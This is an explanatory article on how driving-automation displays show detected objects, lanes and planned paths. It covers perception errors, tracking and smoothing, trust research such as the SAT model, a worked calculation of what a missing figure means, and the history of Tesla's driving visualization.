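# Showing drivers what driving automation perceives: detected objects, lanes and planned paths

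## What the displays show and how the picture is made

A driving display shows what a car's driving software has detected around the car and, usually, what the software plans to do next. It may take up part of the instrument cluster, a center screen or the windshield. A common design places stock 3D figures of cars, trucks and pedestrians around a model of the ego vehicle, the car that carries the sensors. Lane lines run past the figures, and a ribbon or line marks the planned path, the trajectory the car is set to follow over the next few seconds. It is an open question whether people who see errors on the display learn the software's limits, or whether a tidy picture leads them to trust the software too much.

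A driver approaches a crossing while the automation steers and controls speed. The driver can see a pedestrian standing at the curb, but the screen shows only the crossing and two parked cars. The car may not have detected the person and may not brake, but the missing figure has other possible explanations. The software may have detected the person with too little confidence to draw a figure, or only a tenth of a second ago. The designers may have chosen not to show people on the sidewalk. In some newer cars, the network that controls braking may respond to the person without using the object list that feeds the screen. The driver cannot tell from the screen which explanation is right. If a figure does appear, some part of the software has registered a pedestrian, but the driver still cannot be sure that the car will yield.

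### Who has to watch the road

The level of automation determines what a person in the car should do about the missing figure. The usual names for the levels come from SAE International's *J3016_202104 Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), an engineering standard that defines six levels, from 0 to 5, three of which are relevant here.

- Partial automation (Level 2) steers and controls speed continuously, while the driver watches the road and remains fully responsible. The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), uses a different name for it: NHTSA's *Levels of Automation* has "Additional Driver Assistance", with the gloss "You drive, you monitor."
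- Conditional automation (Level 3) handles all of the driving, while the driver stays available to take over on request.
- High automation (Level 4) is fully responsible within limited service areas and needs no human driver there.

The most important division for a display is between Levels 2 and 3. According to SAE International's *Automated Driving*, a summary of the standard's first edition, the human monitors the road up to Level 2, and the system does so from Level 3 on. NHTSA tells car buyers that even the highest level now available to consumers requires their full attention.

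A supervising driver who notices that a pedestrian is missing from the display can get ready to brake, and should be paying attention to the pedestrian whatever the screen shows. The display can still help if it reveals a weakness in the automation before the car's behavior does. Some automation errors are silent failures, which come with no warning, so only an attentive driver can catch them, and a gap on the screen may be the only early sign. The display can also do harm by drawing the driver's eyes away from the road or by convincing the driver that the car is watching the road for them.

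A passenger under high automation doesn't have to be ready to brake, but the display can affect whether they feel safe and choose to ride again. Conditional automation falls between supervising and riding as a passenger. The driver may be reading until the car signals them to take over, and then has a few seconds to regain situation awareness, which means understanding what is around the car, what it means and what will happen next. Much of the research on driving displays puts participants in the passenger's position, so applying its results to supervising drivers requires care.

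### From sensor frame to screen

*Effects of Scene Detection, Scene Prediction, and Maneuver Planning Visualizations on Trust* (Colley, Rädler and colleagues, 2022) describes the classical arrangement, in which cameras, radars, lidars (laser scanners), maps and satellite positioning feed a model of the environment. Software detects the objects in it, predicts what they will do, and plans the car's maneuver. A display can use output from any of these stages, and each stage can lose or add information before the picture reaches the driver.

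A sensor frame is one camera image or one lidar sweep, and it can miss much of the scene for physical reasons. Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues (2020) point out in *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* that a distant object covers fewer camera pixels and returns fewer lidar points, and that dark surfaces can degrade lidar. *PEM* (2023), a later treatment of perception errors, adds occlusion, where one road user hides another. If a van hides a pedestrian, the frame contains no data about the pedestrian for later stages to use.

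**Detection.** A neural network marks objects in the frame and gives each a type, a position and a confidence score. Piazzoni and colleagues describe the result as OM = W + E, where OM is the software's object map, W is the world and E is the error. They sort errors into misses (real objects absent from the map), phantoms (mapped objects that do not exist), wrong types (a cyclist entered as a pedestrian) and wrong measurements (a position two meters off).

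The confidence score does not reliably show which of these has happened. Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025) note in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* that weather and light affect both the detections and their scores, so some wrong detections get high confidence and some correct ones get low confidence. They propose a separate monitor that learns the conditions (weather, type of street, time of day, image contrast) in which the detector tends to fail. A list of objects leaves out this information, which is arguably what a driver would most like to know.

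Tracking links an object's detections in single frames into a track, which gives the object's speed and direction. *Simple Online and Realtime Tracking* (Bewley, Ge and colleagues, 2016) describes SORT, a much simplified tracker that illustrates the process. SORT moves the box around each known object forward, assuming constant velocity, and measures how far each newly detected box overlaps each predicted one. It then picks the set of pairings with the best total overlap. It uses each matched detection to correct the track and leaves unmatched tracks at their predicted positions. A screen that draws tracks will therefore sometimes show an object where no sensor has just detected one.

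Tracking errors can also be invisible on the screen. In one simulation, Piazzoni and colleagues had the software detect a jaywalking pedestrian perfectly in every frame but randomly lose track of the person, each time treating them as a new object. As the chance of a loss approached one half, the software could no longer estimate the pedestrian's speed, so it did not predict that the pedestrian would cross the car's path, and it did not brake. The researchers compare this with the fatal collision of an experimental automated car with a pedestrian in March 2018. A display of the current detections would have shown the simulated pedestrian in the right place throughout.

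**Prediction.** The software next estimates where other road users will go. Colley and colleagues used a network that estimated whether a pedestrian meant to cross the street, and put a colored circle above each person: dark blue for crossing, light blue for staying on the sidewalk, and yellow for unclear. A display without such marks doesn't show these predictions, so two pedestrians at the curb may look identical even when the software predicts that one will wait and the other will step out.

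The planner computes the car's path from the object map, so errors in the map carry over into the path. The planner can also fail when the map is correct. In one pedestrian scenario, Piazzoni and colleagues found that Apollo 3.5, an open-source driving system, failed even when the simulator gave it the true positions of everything around it. They attributed the failure to planning. A display would have shown the surroundings correctly during that failure. The planner also keeps recomputing the path, so a steady line on the screen can make the path look settled when it may still change.

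**Selection.** Designers then decide which objects the driver sees. Colley and colleagues marked every object they considered relevant to the driving task, including pedestrians, cyclists, vehicles and signposts, because they assumed that viewers would think an unmarked object had not been detected. They left out pedestrians' predicted walking paths, reasoning that a path along the sidewalk hardly matters to the car's plan. A carmaker worried about clutter has reason to leave out distant cars, people far from the road, or anything for which it has no graphic. An object missing from the screen may then have been either undetected or deliberately left out.

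An object-model display places a stock 3D model at the position of each object. Piazzoni and colleagues describe an object with nine numbers (three each for position, rotation and size) and a type, which was either "vehicle" or "pedestrian" in their experiments. The graphics software then draws a complete person with arms and a stride, or a car with windows and wheels, but nearly all of that detail comes from the model library. The display omits the real person's clothing, gaze and raised hand. It also omits the confidence score unless the designers show it with color or transparency. If the library has no model for a type of object, such as a horse-drawn cart, the display shows the nearest substitute or nothing.

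### Smoothing

A screen that drew each frame's detections as they arrived would flicker, with figures appearing, vanishing, jumping or changing type from moment to moment. *Failing to Learn* (2017) reports that neural-network detectors often fail to find the same object in successive frames, even when little has moved. Smoothing steadies the displayed scene by filtering detections over time and hiding uncertain ones. The driving software needs most of this smoothing anyway, since a car that braked for every single-frame false detection would be undrivable. The display may add further smoothing.

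The usual devices are simple, and SORT contains all three.

- A confidence threshold. Bewley and colleagues passed on only detections of people that scored above 50%. An object whose score hovers around the threshold blinks, and a figure at 51% looks as solid as one at 99%.
- Confirmation over several frames. A new track goes through a probationary period in which further detections have to support it. *Tracking Pedestrian Heads in Dense Crowd* (2021) gives three detections as the default setting. This suppresses brief phantoms, and it also delays the appearance of a real pedestrian who steps out from behind a van.
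- Keeping a track alive through missed frames. *Deep Learning-Based Multi-Object Tracking* (2025) sets out the bookkeeping: each track carries a count of missed frames, a match resets the count to zero, and the tracker deletes the track when the count reaches a limit.

How long a tracker should keep an object it no longer detects depends on the purpose. Bewley and colleagues deleted a track after a single missed frame, partly because assuming constant velocity predicts real motion poorly. *Tracking Pedestrian Heads in Dense Crowd* found that keeping tracks longer improved results on its own crowd videos. How steady a display looks therefore depends partly on tuning, so a steadier picture in one car than in another is weak evidence of a better detector.

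The last device can have a large effect, as an example with invented numbers shows. If a detector running at 30 frames a second misses a pedestrian in 10% of frames, a display that draws the raw detections would drop the figure about three times a second. If the display instead keeps a track through up to five missed frames, the figure vanishes only after six misses in a row. If misses were independent, the chance of that in any given six frames would be 0.1⁶, or one in a million, which is roughly one disappearance in ten hours for a pedestrian who stayed in view the whole time. The drawback is that the figure stays on screen for a sixth of a second after the last detection.

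Real misses are correlated. If low sun blinds the camera for two seconds, the detector misses sixty times in a row, and the figure disappears after the sixth miss. Unfamiliar objects are a worse problem. The same 10% average miss rate could arise because the detector always finds nine pedestrians out of ten and never finds the tenth, who is wearing a bulky costume. Smoothing can't make the tenth pedestrian appear on the display, because that pedestrian never gets a track.

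In *The missing link*, Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) tested a lidar detector on recordings of clear daytime driving in a small city. It missed the car directly ahead in about 5% of frames. The tracker in their case study lost an object only after nine consecutive misses at 10 frames a second. If misses at that rate were independent, the tracker would lose the car ahead less than once in a thousand years of continuous following, but this figure depends heavily on that assumption. Salay and colleagues assume independence in their calculation only for typical cars. With an unusual car, they write, one miss makes it likely that all the later detections will fail too. They similarly distinguish position errors caused by rain, which vary from frame to frame, from those caused by a reflective surface, which persist for as long as the surface is there.

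In the worst scenario in their case study, with the ego vehicle at 40 km/h near a stopped car, interrupting braking for 0.48 seconds was enough to cause a collision. Adding the tracker's nine frames, they concluded that a collision takes at least fourteen missed frames. A screen that drew the tracker's output would have kept showing the stopped car for the first nine tenths of a second. A driver who waited for the car to disappear from the screen would have had about half a second left before the system's own brakes could no longer prevent the crash.

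Smoothing removes the short, scattered misses and leaves the long ones, which is arguably what a driver needs. Piazzoni and colleagues randomly removed the vehicle ahead from the object map in simulated car-following. Collisions became rarer as the share of frames with a detection rose, but only up to about 75%. The length of the longest gap in detection mattered far more. On that evidence, most flicker is harmless, and showing it would alarm drivers unnecessarily.

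The argument against smoothing is that flicker carries information about objects near the limit of what the detector can handle. *Failing to Learn* uses disagreement between the tracker and the detector as a cue that the detector has missed something. Smoothing hides this disagreement from the driver, but persistent misses remain and appear on the screen as empty road. To notice one, the driver has to compare the screen with the street, and a driver who is already looking at a missed pedestrian gains little from the comparison.

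### When the driving network needs no object list

In the classical chain, the display and the brakes rely on the same object map. If a pedestrian is missing from the map, the planner can't respond to them either. An empty spot on the display therefore means that the planner has no object there, unless selection or smoothing has left the object out of the picture.

An end-to-end driving network weakens the link between what the display shows and how the car drives. It maps camera input to driving actions without an explicit object list in between, and its training rewards good driving whether or not anything inside the network represents, for example, a pedestrian eight meters ahead. To give the display objects to draw, engineers can add an output branch that decodes them from the network's internal signals, or run a separate detector alongside it. In either case, the car may compute these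 objects only for the screen, and nothing guarantees that the picture agrees with the car's actions.

The display branch and the driving part of the network can disagree in two ways. The car may slow down for something that the display branch does not decode, so the driver feels the car brake while the screen shows an empty road. Or the branch may decode a pedestrian to whom the driving part gives almost no weight. The screen then shows the pedestrian correctly but misleads the driver about how much the pedestrian affects what the car does.

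Such a picture still has some connection to the car's driving decisions. If the two outputs share most of their network, glare that degrades one will often degrade the other. Some designs also keep objects as an intermediate step that the planner uses, which preserves much of the old link. The strength of the connection depends on the design of the particular car and software version, and a driver has no way to see it. In a generated view, a generative neural network synthesizes the image instead of drawing it from an object list, which adds another step at which the picture and the decision can diverge. Tesla's AI-generated Reality View is the prominent example.

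### Trust, and the evidence about it

Research on these displays mostly concerns trust. The generally used definition is from John Lee and Katrina See (2004), who described trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the person is uncertain and vulnerable. Trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do, and over-trust is trust that exceeds the system's abilities. In *Visualizing imperfect situation detection and prediction in automated vehicles*, Jansen, Colley and colleagues (2024) list the consequences of over-trust as overuse, too little monitoring and potential misuse. Trust has to match what the system can do in each situation, because a level of trust that suits a dry motorway at noon may be too high when the same car is facing a low sun.

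Whether more trust is a good result therefore depends on how reliable the car is, though experiments often report it as a success in itself. A display that raises trust in a reliable car may be correcting under-trust, but the same display does harm in a car that misses pedestrians. Lee and See recommended that automation reveal its intermediate results, which is the main theoretical reason for displaying detections at all. Jansen and colleagues add that if a display leaves out uncertainty, users will assume that the function works perfectly. They take this premise from earlier work, and whether drivers reason that way needs testing. They also cite an experiment by Woide and colleagues (2022), in which information about the system supported trust only when people could verify it against the real scene. That result is discouraging for fog and darkness, when drivers would most want help seeing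 but are least able to check the display.

Theories of transparency, such as the situation awareness-based agent transparency model, sort the information that a display could reveal and predict its effects, but experiments must test those predictions. Online and simulator experiments can establish cause because researchers assign people to displays at random, but they are less realistic than driving on a road. Colley and colleagues had 216 people each watch a video of a city drive and imagine sitting in a highly automated car, in sessions that averaged 14 minutes. Researchers can learn about first impressions from such answers, but little about how vigilant drivers are after months of ownership. The choice of scene also matters, since Kaufman (2025) found in *Improving Human-Autonomous Vehicle Interaction in Complex Systems* that the effect of a car's communication errors on riders' trust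 depended on the driving context.

Eye-tracking on real roads records how often and how long drivers look at the screen, but not what they conclude from it. Interviews and surveys with owners give better evidence of those conclusions and reach people with long experience of one system, although participants choose to take part and may misremember. Complaints and crash investigations cover failures with real consequences, but they rarely isolate the display's role. They also leave out uneventful drives on which a driver noticed that an object was missing from the display and got ready to brake.

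## Theory of what a driver should be shown, and tests of its levels

A driver who supervises automation must track both the traffic and the software. Most theory about driving displays starts with the traffic and draws on Mica Endsley's 1995 account of situation awareness. Endsley distinguished three levels. A person first perceives the relevant elements of a scene, then comprehends what they mean together, and then projects what will happen next. A driver might see a ball roll out from behind a parked van, understand that a child may be following it, and expect the child to run into the road. Each level depends on the one before it, so a driver who never saw the ball has no reason to expect the child.

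Pokam Meguia, Chauvin and Debernard (2015), in *Augmented Reality Interface Design for Autonomous Driving*, turned these levels into design questions. They began by asking what drivers should perceive, understand and be able to project about both the surroundings and the system. The questions about the system matter because a driver can fully understand a junction and still not know whether the car is about to stop at it.

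### The SAT model

Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), at the US Army Research Laboratory and the University of Central Florida, tried to specify what people need to know about the machine. *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* proposed the SAT model for people who work with military robots and planning software. The model is based on Endsley's three-level structure but sorts the information that an automated agent reveals about itself. Neither set of levels is related to SAE's levels of automation. The table applies the SAT model to a car.

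| SAT level | What the person learns | Possible form on a driving display | Usual object-model display |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent's current state, goals, intentions and proposed actions | Detected cars and pedestrians, set speed, an arrow for a lane change | Largely present |
| 2 | Its reasoning, and the constraints it takes into account | A highlight on the cyclist for whom the car is slowing, or a notice that glare is blinding a camera | Mostly absent |
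| 3 | Its projection of what will happen, the chance of success, and the uncertainty | Predicted movements of other road users, or a planned path that widens where the forecast is less certain | At most a planned path with no uncertainty |

The planned path is hard to assign to a level. Chen and colleagues classify the routes an agent plans to take as Level 1 information. Their example is a control screen for unmanned vehicles that draws a possible route as a dashed line until the operator confirms it. On that reading, the ribbon ahead of the ego vehicle is Level 1 if it shows only the intended route. It reaches Level 3 when it also shows how the maneuver is likely to turn out, for instance that the system predicts the gap in the next lane will close. A display with stock figures and a ribbon may therefore seem to cover both the present and the future while staying almost entirely on Level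 1.

Level 2 is the larger gap. If a car brakes on an apparently clear road and the display shows no reason, the driver has to guess whether the car reacted to an object that isn't there, a speed limit or a pedestrian the driver overlooked. Chen and colleagues also include an agent's report of what information it lacks in this level. In their example, a robot that cannot tell which areas offer cover from enemy fire has to notify its operator. A car could notify its driver in a similar way, using the failure monitor that Salvi and colleagues proposed.

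A display of what the car currently perceives also omits the system's track record. Chen and colleagues build on John Lee's proposal that people should be able to see an automated system's purpose, process and performance, and the history of all three. A driver who passes the same school every afternoon, for example, would learn a good deal from knowing that the car had failed to detect children there twice in the past month.

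The levels of the SAT model, unlike Endsley's, don't have to build on one another. Chen and colleagues suggest that someone short of time may need only the proposed action and its projected outcome, without the reasoning. Such a display would suit a driver who has two seconds to decide whether to brake.

Their report also states that transparency should not be expected to raise trust. If a system is unreliable and the person learns this from the display, trust should fall. The report's grid of possible outcomes applies easily to driving. When the car is right, the driver can leave it alone (proper use) or override it needlessly (disuse). When the car is wrong, the driver can override it (proper disuse) or let it carry on, which is how over-trust causes harm. A good display raises the rates of both proper use and proper disuse. An experiment in which the car never errs can measure only proper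 use, a limitation that affects nearly all of the studies below.

### Experiments that vary the information

*Investigating what level of visual information inspires trust in a user* (Ma, Morris and colleagues, 2021) is the most direct test of how much to show. Thirty people sat in a stationary van, watched ten dashcam videos of about two minutes each projected on a wall in front of them, and imagined that the vehicle was driving itself. Ten had no display. Another ten had a tablet in place of the instrument panel, which showed UK traffic signs and pictures of what the vehicle could see, such as a car parked in its lane. The remaining ten also saw what the vehicle would do, such as move to the left lane. After each video, all thirty answered 20 questions about trust and willingness to use such a car, which gave a score between 20 and 140.

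Dividing the published group totals by the number of people gives average trust scores of about 91 without a display, 92 with signs and detections, and 105 when the vehicle's next action was added. Seeing what the car had detected barely changed trust. Ma and colleagues suspect that the group shown only signs and detections had extra work because they had to check the display against the road and got no help predicting what the car would do.

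The p-values (below 0.001 for the fullest display against either alternative) are weaker evidence than they seem. Ranking the group totals for the ten videos exactly reproduces the reported test statistic for the first two groups, so the test evidently compared videos rather than people. The fullest display did score highest on every video, but the p-values don't show how well the result would hold up with another thirty participants. Four of the questions were also meant to measure how the feedback affected trust, so a group with more feedback may have scored higher partly because it liked the display. No group saw only the vehicle's next action, so the study cannot separate the effect of that information from the effect of having more information, as Ma and colleagues acknowledge when they suggest testing it alone.

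Other results only partly agree. Ma and colleagues contrast their results with an experiment by Koo and colleagues (2015), in which spoken messages giving the reason for an action ("Obstacle ahead") produced more trust than messages describing the action ("Car is braking") or both together. *AR4CAD* (Müller, Colley and colleagues, 2022), a simulator study with 18 people, found that trust depended heavily on showing driving decisions and information about road users, and less on information tied to a location. The car's decisions therefore mattered in two of these three studies and detected road users in one, and only Koo and colleagues compared reasons with actions. The studies used small samples and different media, so it would be rash to rank SAT levels based on them.

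Varying the combination of information shown is a cleaner way to find out what matters than adding one layer after another. *Principles of transparency for autonomous vehicles*, whose authors include Langlois, Debernard, Pokam and Chauvin, takes this approach. It reports a test of five augmented-reality interfaces with 45 participants, each interface combining some or all of a set of functions that begins with information acquisition. The aim was to find out what drivers who have temporarily handed over the driving need to take it back properly. This is a more demanding standard than trust, since a display could thoroughly reassure drivers and still leave them unprepared to steer.

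Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Transparency on Driver Trust and Reliance*, combined three levels of transparency with two degrees of urgency and examined both trust and reliance. Their premise was that not every level may be necessary. Urgency belongs in such a design because an explanation that is welcome on an empty road may hinder a driver who has to act at once.

How a display presents information matters as well as what it shows. Earlier work had indicated that a car can gain trust by communicating its status and intended behavior, but it was still unclear which kinds of interface do this best. In *The influence of system transparency on trust*, Oliveira, Burns and colleagues (2020) compared how several screen configurations in a highly automated vehicle conveyed hazards, such as vulnerable road users, and the vehicle's own behavior, such as its intended trajectory.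 An earlier study by Oliveira's group, cited by Ma and colleagues, found that people riding in a slow automated pod preferred to monitor the vehicle's state and actions. This is Level 1 information in SAT terms, but the participants were passengers, not supervising drivers.

What people want from a display depends on what they are trying to do. *Developing Situational Awareness for Joint Action with Autonomous Vehicles* (Kaufman, Kirsh and Weibel, 2024) illustrates this with a fictional mother and her 15-year-old son in an automated taxi in the rain. A voice tells them that the car can handle the situation and has never crashed. That is enough to reassure the son, but the mother relaxes only when a screen shows that the car senses the vehicles around it and where it and they will go next. The son, who is learning to drive, wants to know why the car is changing lanes. Kaufman and colleagues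 stipulate that the taxi drives competently in these conditions, so the mother is right to relax. A supervising driver can't assume the car is competent, and the same screen would have calmed the mother just as well if the taxi had been about to overlook a pedestrian.

### Petersen's stopped cars

Questionnaires about trust do not show how people will act on it. Petersen, Robert and colleagues (2019) measured behavior as well, in a University of Michigan experiment reported in *Situational Awareness, Driver's Trust in Automated Driving Systems and Secondary Task Performance*. The information was spoken rather than shown, which matters when applying the results to displays.

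Thirty drivers each completed three sessions of about ten minutes in a simulator. The simulated car kept its lane and speed on a highway with a 70 mph limit, but it could not steer around a stopped vehicle. While the car drove, the driver searched a touchscreen for a letter Q among Os. Four stopped vehicles appeared in each session, two or three of them in the driver's lane. If the driver did not respond to a vehicle in their lane, the car would brake automatically at the last moment.

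In one session the car gave no messages. In another it announced "Stopped vehicle ahead" five seconds before reaching each stopped vehicle. In the third it made that announcement 6.5 seconds before, then added either "No action needed" or "Take control now" at five seconds. Drivers earned one point for each search they completed. They lost 15 points if they came within 76 meters of a stopped vehicle before changing lanes, and 25 points for a collision or automatic braking. The highest scorers won money.

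| | No message | Announcement only | Announcement and instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-reported trust | 27.8 | 30.6 | 31.3 |
| Share of time looking at the road | 18% | 12% | 12.5% |
| Time from the stopped car's appearance to takeover | 9.1 s | 8.0 s | 9.9 s |
| Distance from the stopped car before the lane change | 97 m | 129 m | 85 m |

Trust was higher with either kind of message than with none, but it did not differ significantly between the two kinds. Drivers who received instructions changed lanes 85 meters from the stopped car, compared with 129 meters for drivers who received the other kind of message. Drivers who heard no message changed lanes at 97 meters, which was not significantly different from the 85 meters with instructions. These comparisons don't support the explanation that more information brought drivers closer to the stopped car by raising their trust.

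The timing suggests a simpler explanation, which is that drivers who expected to be told whether to act could keep searching for letters until the instruction came. It came about nine seconds after the stopped vehicle appeared, and drivers in that session took over at 9.9 seconds on average, just after hearing it. With the announcement alone, they took over at 8.0 seconds on average, before the announcement came. They knew they would never be told which lane was blocked, so they had to look for themselves, and once they had looked they had little reason to wait.

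Within the experiment, this was mostly efficient reliance rather than over-trust. None of the three message schemes included a false or missing instruction, the average distance stayed above the 76-meter penalty line, and drivers earned points by waiting. Petersen and colleagues treat the spare attention as a benefit, and they found that higher trust went with better performance on the letter search only when the car gave instructions. But the average margin was only 9 meters, which a car at 70 mph covers in about 0.3 seconds, and the spread of the distances (a standard error of 11 meters) makes it likely that some drivers crossed the line.

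On a real road the same behavior could be dangerous. A driver who waits for "Take control now" is unprotected if the car doesn't detect an obstacle and so never gives the instruction. At 85 meters and 70 mph, the stopped vehicle is 2.7 seconds away. Drivers also looked at the road about a third less when the car gave messages. That could be sensible if the warnings are dependable and the driver is allowed to read until called, but under partial automation it is a failure to supervise. The experiment shows that people will adjust how they direct their attention to rely on information that has always been right. Testing how quickly they would readjust after an error would require an experiment with deliberate errors.

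Researchers can measure situation awareness by freezing a simulation and asking people what is where, or by asking them afterwards to rate their own understanding and how much attention they could spare. Petersen and colleagues used ratings because freezing interrupts the task. Only the session with instructions raised the overall rating significantly, and in that session people looked at the road less than they did without messages but felt that they understood the situation better. That feeling is justified if the car is always right, but a driver may feel the same way and be wrong if the car can miss things.

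### What a missing figure means: an illustrative calculation

Suppose a driver checks the display against the road and notices that a pedestrian at the curb is not on the screen. The probability that the car has missed the pedestrian depends on how often the car misses people and how often the screen leaves out people the car has detected. The following numbers are invented.

Suppose a car misses one relevant object in a thousand, and its display omits 95% of the missed objects. (The other 5% appear anyway, for instance because the display is still drawing an old track.) Suppose the display also omits 1% of the objects the car detects correctly, because of flicker or because the designers chose to leave them out.

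Out of a million relevant objects, the car misses 1,000 and the display omits 950 of those. The car detects the other 999,000 correctly, but the display omits 9,990 of them. The driver could therefore notice 10,940 gaps on the screen, of which 950 are real misses. By Bayes' rule:

P(missed | absent) = (0.001 × 0.95) / (0.001 × 0.95 + 0.999 × 0.01) ≈ 0.087

About 9% of gaps in the display are real misses. The display is quite informative, since a gap is 95 times as likely for a missed object as for a detected one, but real misses are so rare that most gaps are still harmless.

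Now suppose smoothing steadies the picture, so that the display omits only 0.1% of correctly detected objects. Smoothing also keeps some objects on the display when the car misses them, so the display omits only 60% of missed objects. Of the million objects, the display now omits 600 that the car missed and 999 that it detected.

| Per million relevant objects | Without smoothing | With smoothing |
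|---|---|---|
| Gaps on the screen | 10,940 | 1,599 |
| Gaps that are real misses | 950 (about 9%) | 600 (about 38%) |
| Real misses hidden from the driver | 50 | 400 |

Smoothing leaves far fewer gaps, and each one deserves four times as much attention as before. But the display now hides eight times as many real misses, so a driver who takes a displayed figure as proof that the car has registered the person will be wrong more often.

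Which effect is stronger depends on the driver. Chen and colleagues, citing earlier work, attribute the disuse of automation mostly to frequent false alarms, and a driver who has seen ten harmless gaps for every real one has a good reason to stop looking for them. If the driver acts on every gap in the smoothed display, the unsmoothed one catches more misses only if the driver acts on more than about 63% of its gaps (600 divided by 950). Drivers seem unlikely to keep that up over months of commuting. The calculation also counts all misses equally, but smoothing mainly hides brief and mostly harmless ones, so it does less harm than the table suggests unless the designers have smoothed too much.

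Deliberately omitting detected objects can do more damage than flicker. If designers leave out a fifth of correctly detected objects to keep an unsmoothed screen tidy, the 950 real misses are mixed with nearly 200,000 harmless gaps. Fewer than one gap in 200 is then a real miss, so a driver could learn nothing useful from seeing one. This favors either drawing every relevant object the car has detected or omitting objects by a rule simple enough for drivers to learn.

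The result is just as sensitive to conditions. If low sun raises the miss rate from one in a thousand to one in a hundred, and the display behaves as before, the share of gaps that reflect a real miss rises from 9% to 49% on the unsmoothed screen and from 38% to 86% on the smoothed one. The screen looks the same in both conditions, so the driver needs to know how reliable the detector is at the moment to read it correctly.

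No driver will do this arithmetic at a crossing, and showing a percentage on the screen would probably not help. Chen and colleagues review evidence that people misread probabilities near zero and one, the range in which a usable car operates. They note that a rise from 95% to 99% looks slight, although the odds go from 19:1 to 99:1. They recommend graphics and ranges over numbers. In one study they describe, green, yellow and red marks showed how reliable the information behind a planning aid was. Under heavy demands, performance fell less among people who had the marks than among people who had the aid alone. A car could similarly fade the figures on its display or tint the edge of the picture, though evidence from planning tasks may not carry over to a driver at a crossing.

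### Objections to showing more

The most common objection is workload, and Chen and colleagues concede that more information on a screen means more to read and process. They suggest having the software do some of that processing, for example by computing the likely outcome of a plan, and combining the information in one integrated picture. *Situation Awareness-Based Agent Transparency For Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness*, a later summary of simulation experiments on two military projects, reports that operators performed better as the agents became more transparent, and judged them more trustworthy. So more information does not have to overload people. But assessing the agents' plans was part of those operators' job, while a driver has to watch the road, and every element of the picture competes with it for attention.

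More information can also fail to help. Chen and colleagues describe a study of automated air traffic control in which graphics showing the uncertainty in an aircraft's speed and heading improved people's judgments, but adding the projected path produced no significant further gain in accuracy. This result gives carmakers a reason to question the assumption that showing the planned path is an obvious improvement.

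Reading time matters more at high speed. A car at 70 mph covers about 31 meters per second, so a driver who spends two seconds comparing the screen with the street travels over 60 meters before deciding anything. The car can use speech for urgent information, as Petersen and colleagues did, which leaves the eyes free but can carry only a few words. It can also show less when time is short and give the reasons afterwards, in line with the SAT model's allowance for skipping levels. A driver who learns at the next red light that the car braked for a bridge's shadow loses nothing by the delay and may supervise better under the next bridge. Both approaches work only for events that the car recognizes as urgent, so a silent failure triggers neither speech nor a simplified screen.

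Being able to check the information quickly also helps the driver. Woide, Colley and colleagues (2022), in *Effect of System Capability Verification on Conflict, Trust, and Behavior*, found that drivers who could verify what the system told them were less likely to reject an overtaking maneuver by the car. This is an improvement only if the maneuver was safe.

The most serious objection is that the display may not show how the car makes its decisions. Chen and colleagues define transparency in terms of an agent's actual intentions and reasoning. Displaying the object list that the planner uses comes reasonably close to that. But when an end-to-end network drives the car, a highlight on a cyclist as the reason for slowing may be only another program's guess about the network. That could mislead drivers more than showing no reason, because it looks like an explanation.

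Defenders of such displays can reply that the picture can be useful without causing the car's behavior, as long as it fails when the driving fails. By the calculation above, a gap's value as a warning depends on how much more often the display omits objects the car fails to respond to than objects it responds to properly. If those rates are 95% and 1%, a gap is a valuable sign even if the picture doesn't cause the car's behavior. If both are 1%, because the display's detector and the driving network fail independently, the chance of a real miss stays at one in a thousand when the driver sees a gap. Engineers could estimate both rates for a given software version from recorded drives, but a driver could not.

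## Tesla's driving display and other production screens

Drivers who can't measure how often the display disagrees with the car's driving depend on what the carmaker says about the display. Tesla's description has become more guarded. When it announced the first Autopilot steering software in 2015, it promised drivers "intuitive access to the information their car is using" (Electronic Specifier, *Tesla introduces Autopilot Version 7.0*). Its most capable partial automation is now Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD. In the current Model S owner's manual, in the chapter *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, Tesla warns that the display "may not be a holistic representation" of what the software takes into account.

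### From lane lines to a street scene

Tesla's 2015 software steered within a lane, changed lanes when the driver tapped the turn signal, and kept its distance from traffic. GPS World reported that it came with a redesigned instrument panel. According to Cristovao's *All Tesla FSD Visualizations and What They Mean*, a guide on an owners' website, Tesla at first drew only road markings and some vehicles. This display closely matched the software's task, since the lane and the car ahead were the main things it had to follow.

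Tesla shows its driving visualization on a screen behind the steering wheel in the Model S and Model X. The Model 3 and Model Y don't have that screen, so Tesla puts the visualization on the driver's side of the center screen (Nedelea, 2021, *Check Out Tesla FSD V9 And Its New ‘Mind Of Car’ Feature*).

In December 2019 Tesla added stoplights, stop signs and some road markings to the driving display in cars with its newest computer. Electrek's *First look at Tesla’s ‘Full Self-Driving Sneak Preview’* (2019) quotes the release notes, in which Tesla warned that the signs and lights on the screen "will not stop the car". The display therefore showed objects that the car might not respond to. The drawn lights changed color with the real ones, so a driver approaching a red light on Autopilot could have seen a red light on the screen while the car continued toward the junction.

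Tesla later linked these graphics to braking. The company explains on its Autopilot support page that the car shows a red line where it will stop and slows for it even when the light is green, unless the driver confirms that it is safe to go on. A message gives the reason for the stop and the distance to it. Tesla has rarely told owners exactly what a missing element means, but it says here that if the message doesn't name a light color, the car has not confirmed what the light is showing.

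The first test versions of FSD for city streets showed a rougher picture made of colored outlines. Cristovao, in *Tesla to Update FSD Visualizations*, described it as mostly a debugging aid. He wrote that the software gives each object probabilities for what it might be, and that the screen probably showed only the most likely one.

In July 2021, Tesla released FSD Beta version 9, which showed a wider and clearer view of the car's surroundings and moved the apps on the instrument panel aside. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, called the display "mind of car", a name that could easily lead owners to think it showed everything the software knew. Tesla warned in the release notes that the software "may do the wrong thing at the worst time".

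Over the next fourteen months, Tesla added speed bumps to the display and drew its sedans with wheels and windows. It also began to stretch or shrink each stock vehicle graphic to the size the software had measured. Not a Tesla App (2022) also lists open doors, turn signals and a new graphic for brake lights. In 2022, FSD Beta 10.69.2 began showing a pile of debris in place of any object the software couldn't identify. The pile doesn't match the object's shape, but it shows the driver that the car has detected something there.

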